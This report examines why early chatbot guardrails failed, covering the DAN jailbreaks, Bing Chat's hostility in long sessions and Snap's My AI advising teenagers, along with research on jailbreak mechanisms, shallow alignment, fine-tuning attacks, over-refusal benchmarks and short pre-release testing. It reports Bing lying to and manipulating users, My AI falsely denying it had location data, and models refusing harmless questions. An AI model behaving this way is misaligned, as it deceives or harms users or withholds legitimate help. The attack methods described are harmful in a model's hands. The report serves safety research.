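Press reports of the time give only a rough idea of how long a bypass worked before OpenAI patched it. Five versions of DAN appeared in about two months, or roughly one every two weeks. It is doubtful that each one responded to a patch, because some users were probably revising the prompt for fun. A prompt that "stopped working" may not have been patched either, since ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random and can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. OpenAI tended not to discuss how it dealt with particular loopholes. A reasonable guess is that the most popular bypasses lasted days to weeks. Obscure ones may have lasted much longer, because nobody had drawn OpenAI's attention to them.

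### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft did a good deal of testing before it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) says that red-teaming of the underlying model, GPT-4, began in the late summer of 2022, and that experts then red-teamed Bing itself in numerous rounds. Microsoft also used classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, gave the model standing instructions, required people to sign in, and admitted them gradually from a waitlist.

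Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious in about a week. According to TechYes, it insulted users, lied to them and tried to manipulate them emotionally. Users also reported threats, and Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* mentions professions of love. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post on the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called this description very diplomatic.

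Microsoft offered two explanations. In a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to reply in the user's tone, so a hostile user could get hostile replies. The company thought this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

Soon afterwards Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In the announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

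The cap was a crude guardrail, but Microsoft could impose it without retraining the model, and it ended conversations well before the point where trouble usually began. It didn't change the model's tendencies, though, and it also prevented harmless long conversations. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within about a week, said it intended to raise it further, and added settings that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone.

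In the first-week post, Microsoft argued that it had to develop such a product in public because this "can't be done solely in the lab". That is only partly convincing here, because asking a chatbot 15 questions in a row is easy to do in a lab. But the company missed that people would want to do this, because it hadn't fully foreseen that they would use a search engine for "social entertainment".

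### My AI and its young users

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, moved faster than Microsoft and had a much younger audience. According to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first assessment of the data protection risks 24 February, and three days later it released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5% for Snapchat as a whole in 2024.

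Snap told the regulator that it sent OpenAI a set of instructions with each user's message and checked the reply against a list of terms. If the reply contained a listed term, the user got an error message. Some queries produced vetted information and self-help resources instead. Users also saw a notice when they first opened the chat. As quoted by Vice, it said that My AI was designed to avoid harmful responses but "may not always be successful".

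By 10 March, eleven days after the launch, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology had tested the chatbot by signing up as a 13-year-old girl and describing the start of a romance with someone 18 years older. Dazed reports that the chatbot congratulated him and, when he mentioned plans for a first sexual encounter, recommended safe sex but also gave advice on setting the mood. Later that month, it told a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old how to mask the smell of alcohol.

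Snap announced changes about six weeks after the launch, in *Early learnings from My AI and new safety enhancements*. My AI would consider the user's registered birthdate, even if the user never mentioned an age. Snap would also add OpenAI's moderation technology and temporarily block people who misused the chatbot. Parents would be able to see whether and how often their teenagers used it. Using the birthdate was sensible, but it can't have been enough on its own. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), which summarizes a later and still unproven complaint, describes tests in which users told the chatbot they were 12 or 15 and got bad advice anyway.

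Snap also reported that only 0.01% of My AI's replies were "non-conforming", which it defined as containing references to things like violence, illicit drugs or sexually explicit terms. Advice to a child about candles and music might not contain any such references, so Snap may well have counted some of the worst answers as acceptable.

On 19 April, about two weeks after announcing these changes, Snap opened My AI to all its users. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said the company was "also working to establish guardrails" (Sternlicht, 2023). Two days later, *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reported that the chatbot was telling users it had no access to data that it did have. A list of forbidden terms can't catch a false statement that contains none of them. The fixes also seem to have been incomplete. When reviewers for Common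 Sense Media's *My AI* tried to reproduce the earlier public failures, they could still easily get similar results.

### Were the guardrails only skin deep?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and a sceptic about current AI, thought that patches to ChatGPT's guardrails would keep failing. In a February 2023 essay, republished in Communications of the ACM, he called OpenAI's guardrails "only skin deep". He argued that ChatGPT works by the similarity between strings of words. It refuses a violent request because the request resembles ones that people trained it to refuse, and it has no concept of violence or of why someone should avoid it. A patch therefore blocks only requests that resemble the reported one. Marcus expected OpenAI to fix the examples he published and users to find others soon. One of his correspondents had got medical misinformation out of ChatGPT, including invented studies,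 after two months of repairs and a huge amount of public feedback.

He was right that variants would keep coming, as the numbered versions of DAN show. But some evidence suggests that the patches were not entirely superficial and that fixing one bypass also helped against similar ones. By February, The Washington Post reports, simply asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and users had to write something more elaborate. According to Metz, another role-play prompt, which could get lock-picking instructions from the original ChatGPT, worked only occasionally on GPT-4. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on forbidden requests are consistent with these reports. The evidence is limited, and one piece of it comes from the company, but it suggests that known bypasses became rarer and that new ones took more work.

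New jailbreaks were still appearing. Albert had received one that could get weapon-making instructions from GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz he expected "sort of a race" in which old jailbreaks stop working and people find new ones.

Marcus also conceded that the guardrails worked most of the time. ChatGPT stayed online, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, a day after its release in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after about three days in November 2022, both because of their output. Most people who type something offensive into a chatbot give up when it refuses, so a superficial guardrail can prevent a lot of casual misuse, though it does much less against someone willing to spend an evening trying to get around it.

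### Embarrassment and injury

Developers also replied to critics that they wanted to find these failures early. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models, and that he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time. It is better to learn that role-play defeats a guardrail when the result is a conspiracy theory about Kennedy than when the model can give real help with a weapon. Microsoft (2023) made a similar argument about Bing, saying that what it learned from the preview was critical to its ability to admit more users. The argument is good if the failures do little harm and the company learns from them.

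The guardrail failures in ChatGPT and Bing Chat seem to have caused little harm. Reports of the DAN jailbreak and of Bing Chat's hostile replies describe offensive, false or alarming text but don't identify anyone injured by it. The companies were embarrassed, and some users were no doubt upset.

AI Dungeon had identifiable victims, but the attempted remedy hurt many of them. Players lost accounts unfairly, and strangers read their private fiction. A security flaw also exposed every story in the game, and a player who analysed 188,000 of them found that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content. These are real wrongs, though not physical injuries. Oddly, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 402* names Latitude, the game's developer, as the party harmed.

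My AI is the hardest case to judge. Raskin and the Post's reporter were adults, so their tests showed a danger but did not document an injury. In September 2023, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, recorded reports that the chatbot had posed as an adult and proposed meeting a 13-year-old girl. The OECD's *Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses as Adult, Suggests Meeting 13-Year-Old Girl* (2023) classifies this as harm that had already occurred, but the classification is based on a news story, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the West Virginia complaint refers to a "purported" 13-year-old.

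Official action has not settled whether Snap's chatbot, My AI, has harmed its users. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap's risk assessments were inadequate, but it later accepted a revised one and issued no enforcement notice. Its decision was about data protection, so it made no finding on whether the chatbot's advice had hurt anyone. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint to the Justice Department over alleged "risks and harms to young users", but kept the complaint itself confidential (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). Snap replied that the complaint failed "to identify any tangible harm", and one commissioner, Andrew Ferguson, said the complaint had many problems (Los Angeles Times, *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, 2025). Utah has also sued Snap, with claims about My AI among others (Utah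 Department of Commerce, *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users*, 2025).

The lack of a documented injury is fairly weak evidence that no one was hurt. A teenager who followed the chatbot's advice on hiding alcohol had no reason to report it, and outsiders couldn't search Snap's records of the conversations. The case for failing early is also weakest here, because so many of the testers were children who hadn't agreed to it. Tristan Harris, who publicized Raskin's test, wrote that "our kids are not a test lab". Snap also didn't need the public to find this problem, since Raskin found it with a false age and a few messages, and Snap's staff could have done the same before 27 February.

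## Why did the first guardrails break so easily?

People who got past ChatGPT's guardrails in its first months mostly used trial and error, and few could have explained why a bypass worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations. A chatbot's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe, and the safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the chatbot can understand.

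### Competing aims

By 2023, a chatbot such as GPT-4 had learned to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but a jailbreak can make refusal conflict with either of the other two. It can add harmless-looking instructions that leave little room for a refusal, or set up a text that a refusal would be a very odd way to continue. The model then has to go against some part of its training, and that may be the safety part. According to Wei and colleagues, the DAN role-play exploited both conflicts.

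They trace the problem to training objectives like InstructGPT's, which subtracts a penalty, with strength β, when the model drifts away from its starting point. A model that maximized that reward perfectly would have these odds of refusing rather than answering:

odds of refusing = starting model's odds × e^((r_refuse − r_answer)/β)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer and β is 0.5, so that the last factor is e^4, or about 55. If the starting model refuses once for every ten times it answers, the trained model's odds of refusing are 5.5 to 1, so it refuses about 85% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, the trained model refuses only about 0.5% of the time, even though the reward gap is still 2 points. A smaller β would give the safety reward more weight, but it would also weaken the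 protection against strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the attacks. Under one attack of this type, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of test requests, compared with 6% when they replaced the key instruction with a neutral one. Reversing the instructions in another attack cut its success rate from 25% to zero. So the conflict seems to matter, not just the extra text. But the companies kept the details of their training secret, and the team acknowledged that its confirmation was indirect.

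### Inputs that safety training missed

A model first learns from a huge and varied collection of text, while its safety training uses a much smaller and more conventional one. It can therefore acquire abilities for which its safety training included no examples of refusals. For instance, it may understand a language with little text online well enough to answer a request in it, even if its safety training included few or no refusals in that language.

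Wei and colleagues found the same effect with encoded requests, which exposed a weakness only in the more capable of the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model, usually couldn't make sense of the requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 understood them much better and gave harmful answers to 34%.

Each new ability gives safety training something else to cover, which makes it harder for guardrails to keep pace with capability. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small text filter can't flag a message it can't decode, which is a good argument against relying on one. The argument has less force against classifiers that use the main model's own activations, since these can draw on the main model's processing of the message.

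The team tried 28 attacks on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the developers had already had a chance to train against requests like these. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32, and Claude v1.3 answered none. With the attacks, both models answered every request at least once. An answer counted if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate, so this result probably overstates how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

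Claude also shows the limits of patching one weakness at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other kinds of attack still worked. Claude even refused a harmless test request when the team presented it as role-play.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety training also had most of its effect at the very beginning of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, where they could compare the chat model with the base model, which had no safety training.

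Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Researchers then made base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a short refusal too. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. A base model's training text includes many refusals, so the model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore produce most of a model's apparent safety by teaching it to open with a refusal.

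To measure how deep the training went, the team took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat model with the base model one token at a time. At each position, both models assigned probabilities to the next token, given the request and the answer so far. The team compared these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models agree exactly:

D = Σ p_chat(t) log(p_chat(t) / p_base(t))

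The sum runs over every possible next token t. Suppose there are only two, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the chat model gives them 95% and 5%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.99. Forty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might split 60–40 where the base model splits 55–45, giving a divergence of 0.005. These numbers are invented, but for both families, the real divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later.

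A model like this has little to stop it once it has begun a harmful answer. When the team supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens supplied, the rate was 57%. This helps explain why so many different jailbreaks worked, since an attacker only needed to get the model past the opening of its answer.

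The reason training stops there is partly arithmetic. The probability of a whole harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

A model that never starts a harmful answer can look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it would always continue one once started. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it rewards answers that the model itself writes, and a model that almost always refuses immediately rarely produces the half-finished harmful answers from which it could learn to stop. People who write demonstrations don't supply them either, since nobody naturally writes two sentences of dangerous instructions and then declines to continue.

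Qi and colleagues therefore made such examples artificially. They fine-tuned (further trained) the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained it to refuse from the start half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original replies to keep it useful.

This worked surprisingly well for such a small change. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. On the same 330 instructions, the success rate of attacks that vary the settings for random word choice fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Attacks that use a computer search to find an effective input fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model lost little usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5%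 of the time, compared with 51.8% before the change. But this was one model with 7 billion parameters, and an attacker who knew about the new training might have done better.

Later work suggests that depth is a real and fixable part of the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged training method and compares it with a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It reports that average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The improvement extended beyond the opening of the answer, and the staged models were also better at resisting attacks that bypass the opening.

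Models may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that their internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is hard to find in the answer's own tokens, but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Marcus had argued that ChatGPT refused requests based on similarity of wording and had no concept of violence. This evidence comes from later models and doesn't establish that they understand violence as people do. But it suggests that they represent harmfulness in some form, and that safety training had failed to connect this to what they wrote.

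### How harmless training wears refusals away

Businesses often fine-tune a model on examples from their own work, for instance to make it answer customers in the right style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through a collection called Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another called Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca. A company that trains a safe model to tutor schoolchildren might therefore make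 it less safe without noticing.

Deliberate attacks were much more effective. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded, but its screening flagged none of the researchers' examples, including a larger set of 100 openly harmful ones. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, so the company may have since closed this gap.

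Shallow alignment probably explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example. If a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.1%, the loss there is 6.9, compared with 0.69 for a later token with a probability of 50%. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest loss, which here are the opening tokens that safety training had changed. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates.

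The explanation is less certain for harmless data. The earlier team suggested that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Almost every example in such data answers the request directly, so the model may also learn to begin every reply that way.

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helps somewhat. When Qi and colleagues added 500 refusal examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did no better.

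The 2024 team protected the opening tokens instead. Its method multiplies the usual training signal at each token by

w = 2σ(β(log p_original − log p_new))

where σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's reward model and β now sets how tightly the method holds each token in place. At the start, the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. Suppose the new model then makes a token ten times as likely as the original did. With β at 2, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.02 and learning there almost stops. With β at 0.1, which it used after the fifth token, w is still 0.89.

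After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 88.9% of the time with ordinary training and 4.6% with this method. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, the rates were 23.4% and 3.2%, and the method's summaries were nearly as good as those from ordinary training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use the method on every customer's job, but it can't make people who have downloaded the model use it.

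### Why a downloaded model cannot be patched

When OpenAI learned of a bypass for ChatGPT, it could update the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but the old copies stay on other people's computers, and their owners don't have to replace them. The developer also cannot see what those copies produce, so it cannot study suspicious requests or ban accounts. Anyone who wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune the model in private and try as many times as they like.

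Fine-tuning breaks guardrails so easily because safety training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, as OpenAI had acknowledged about GPT-4. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* points out that better training text would not entirely solve this, because a model trained only on textbooks could still learn from chemistry textbooks how to poison someone.

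Developers have therefore tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge or make it hard to recover. So far this has been fragile, and research cited by Bengio and colleagues shows that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. This is probably because unlearning often suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it, so the model can relearn a subject from far less data than it first needed. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that protections for open-weight models were still immature. Filtering the original training data is more durable, but it can't help with a model that people have already downloaded.

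Open-weight models can also help people attack closed ones. In July 2023 Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues used the parameters of open models to search automatically for text that would get past the models' refusals. The same text worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, suggested to a research audience that it worked on all of them because they learn from large parts of the internet and so are in some sense alike.

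The search produced text that looked like gibberish, and on 1 September another team reported a filter that could detect it. By 23 October, according to Science News, a third team had a method that produced readable text and passed such filters, so the filter had lasted less than eight weeks as a general defence. The companies had also updated their chatbots against the published examples.

### The cost of refusing more

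A developer can respond to jailbreaks by making a model refuse more, but this makes the model less useful. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *XSTest* with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some used a violent word innocently, as in killing weeds, while others asked about historical events or violence in a video game. The team also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, such as asking about killing a person instead of a computer process, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

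The researchers read every reply themselves. They counted a refusal as partial if the model also gave some help, such as a warning that killing time is unsafe followed by tips for passing it at an airport. The results on the harmless questions were:

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
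| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral's results show most clearly how tightening a guardrail can make a model refuse harmless questions, since only the instructions changed. The original model refused almost no requests, even the most dangerous ones in the test. Adding a short set of safety instructions made it safer, but the number of harmless questions it fully or partly refused rose from 4 to 47. These included a question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film.

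Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It refused to explain how to kill an opponent in a video game, and even without the system prompt it declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training that made models too sensitive to particular words. After this and other criticism, Meta stopped recommending the system prompt. Refusals fell but remained common.

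GPT-4 did best overall. It refused all but one of the harmful requests, and most of its false refusals involved private details of fictional characters. So a better model can do well at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These rates don't measure how often people met false refusals in ordinary use, because the team chose its questions to provoke them.

More recently, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly downloadable classifiers that screen a model's prompts. Three from the LlamaGuard family wrongly blocked about 1–3% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on new prompts written for the test.

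Young suspects that some classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. That is plausible, but the new prompts also differed in kind. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, and many presented the request as business or research, which probably made them harder to classify. The public prompts included many harmless ones, so a lenient classifier would do better on them even if it had memorized nothing. The paper also reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but the counts from its sources add up to 1,545. The large drop deserves attention, but small differences between classifiers don't.

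Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, go further and propose that any attempt to minimize the risk of harmful output must make a system less useful or harder to use. They work for a company that sells guardrails, and they count both delays and false refusals as drawbacks. They note that checking answers with a language model can be more accurate than using a simple classifier but is typically 5 to 10 times slower. Their claim is true of moving a threshold, but GPT-4's results suggest it is too strong as a general law. Still, a developer in a hurry is likely to change the threshold or the system prompt first, because either takes an afternoon and better training can take months.

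### Is there a limit in principle?

Each weakness so far might have a remedy, such as wider safety training or deeper refusals. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that some jailbreak will still exist unless training removes the bad behaviour completely.

They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

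P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A score between −1 and +1 rates the behaviour in each sentence. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- The bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ.
- The two components remain distinguishable. On average, each new sentence typical of P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, measured as a difference in log probability.

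Given these, there is always a prompt that brings the model's average score as close as one likes to γ, or below it. The reason is similar to how a reader guesses who wrote an anonymous letter. Each sentence is evidence, and enough evidence overcomes a strong initial belief. After n sentences typical of the bad component, the odds in its favour are roughly

odds = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

With α at one in a thousand and β at 1, the odds become even after about 7 sentences. If better safety training reduces α to one in a million, they become even after about 14, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable, which would raise β. With β at 2 and α still at one in a thousand, the odds would become even after 3 or 4 sentences.

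Three further theorems extend the result. Two show that a protective system prompt gives only finite protection and that a user can reach the same point through a series of short messages. Both need extra assumptions, including a limit on how much the evidence from each sentence can vary. The third shows that generating several answers and picking the best one does not guarantee safety, since all of them may be bad under a strong enough attack.

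How worrying this is depends on the assumptions. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, but assuming that the two components stay distinguishable for as long as the attacker keeps writing is a much stronger claim. A model trained to become more suspicious as a conversation goes on might not behave this way. Wolf and colleagues found supporting evidence in Meta's LLaMA models, where they could estimate β and prompts built by the method in their proof caused bad behaviour. But those models are old and were much less protected than current products.

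The theorem also covers only the model itself, not added safeguards such as a separate classifier that withholds the answer, a limit on conversation length or a ban after the third attempt. It doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, though filtering the training data could hardly guarantee that.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) deals with a different limit, the highest reward a developer can get for a given amount of change from the original model. In tests on safety and summarization, generating several answers and picking the one with the highest reward came close to this limit. This is compatible with Wolf's result about choosing among answers, because a method can be nearly the best possible on typical requests and still fail on one designed to defeat it.

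### Can a model be safe on its own?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even if a developer solved these problems and had a model that refused every request it recognized as harmful, the model still wouldn't be safe. Their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, holds that whether an output does harm depends largely on who uses it and how, and the model usually lacks this information.

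Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To prevent such emails reliably, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write ordinary work emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, for example in email filters.

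The argument is convincing for emails, code and most other everyday text. It also explains why some false refusals persist even in good models: the woman locked out of her shed and a burglar can type identical questions, so training on the text can't teach a model to tell them apart. The argument applies less well to a detailed recipe for a nerve agent. Hardly anyone needs one for a good purpose, so refusing does little harm and doesn't require much information about the person asking. The argument also allows for a developer using context that the model lacks, such as an account's history.

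Those who defend guardrails on the model itself can accept most of this and still argue that a guardrail can be worth having without being perfect. Qi and colleagues wrote that no measure against harmful fine-tuning would be perfect, but that each would "increase the cost of re-purposing models for harm". If misuse takes more skill, time or money, fewer people will attempt it.

The strength of this reply depends on how large the added cost is. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it was under 20 cents, plus the knowledge of how to fine-tune a model, which wouldn't have deterred anyone serious. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that bypassing safeguards is getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Part of that evidence is about data poisoning, in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when it later receives a particular prompt.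 An attacker has to insert those documents before training, which is very different from talking a finished chatbot out of a refusal, so this is only indirect evidence about the cost of a jailbreak.

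## How fast were the products released, and how much time did safety testing get?

Deeper refusals and broader safety training take months to develop and test, and ChatGPT's popularity gave OpenAI strong reasons to hurry. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the first million users on 5 December 2022, five days after the launch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 would have harmed about ten people in ChatGPT's first week, 5,000 in a week in April 2025 and 12,000 in a week in September 2026.

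Releases also came closer together. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months later, with GPT-3.5 in between. It released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, then o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 over the next 15 months. At Anthropic, 56 days separated Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days later. These intervals probably exaggerate the acceleration, because a new version number now often means a smaller change than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though smaller changes still need testing.

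### From months to days

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, according to sources in an April 2025 Financial Times investigation summarized in JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The testers found worrying capabilities only after two months. They probably spent some of that time working out what to look for, since few people had tested such a capable model. Even so, a one-week test might well have missed those capabilities.

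In the spring of 2024, OpenAI allowed one week for some of the tests of GPT-4o. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe such as a bioweapon attack or cyberattack. The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal republished, that staff complained about the schedule and that OpenAI had invited them to a launch party before the testing began. One staff member said, "We basically failed at the process."

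OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed beforehand and lined up evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with management to release an earlier version, which it had already tested, if the results were alarming.

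Outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. So the Post's one-week figure covers only the catastrophe tests, and comparing it directly with GPT-4's six months would overstate the drop in testing time.

Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Less than a year later, eight employees and outside testers told the Financial Times that they had "just days" for evaluations. The paper's sources said the schedule for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had shrunk to under a week. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said automated tests let it check more in less time.

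Some of the criticism was about what OpenAI tested rather than for how long. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks to see how much they could help a determined attacker, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. This is a serious gap, given how cheaply fine-tuning removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Testers also often worked on "checkpoints", versions from before the end of training, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

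The table shows how long some outside testers had with a model before its release. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The figures are from miclchen, who collected them from system cards and testers' reports with the help of an AI model. Miclchen checked only some of them, so individual entries could be wrong.

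| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks in METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
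| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing time seems to have dropped most between GPT-4 and the models of 2024. Since then it has mostly stayed between a few days and three weeks, with no clear trend. METR's time with o3 also shows that the "days" reported by the Financial Times didn't apply to every tester. But three weeks seems to be near the upper limit. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers a developer that used nine outside testing groups, none of which had continuous access for more than three weeks.

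A week or two may well be enough to run existing tests, but designing a new test takes longer, and automation helps less with that. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close, since METR first got access to it exactly four weeks before release.

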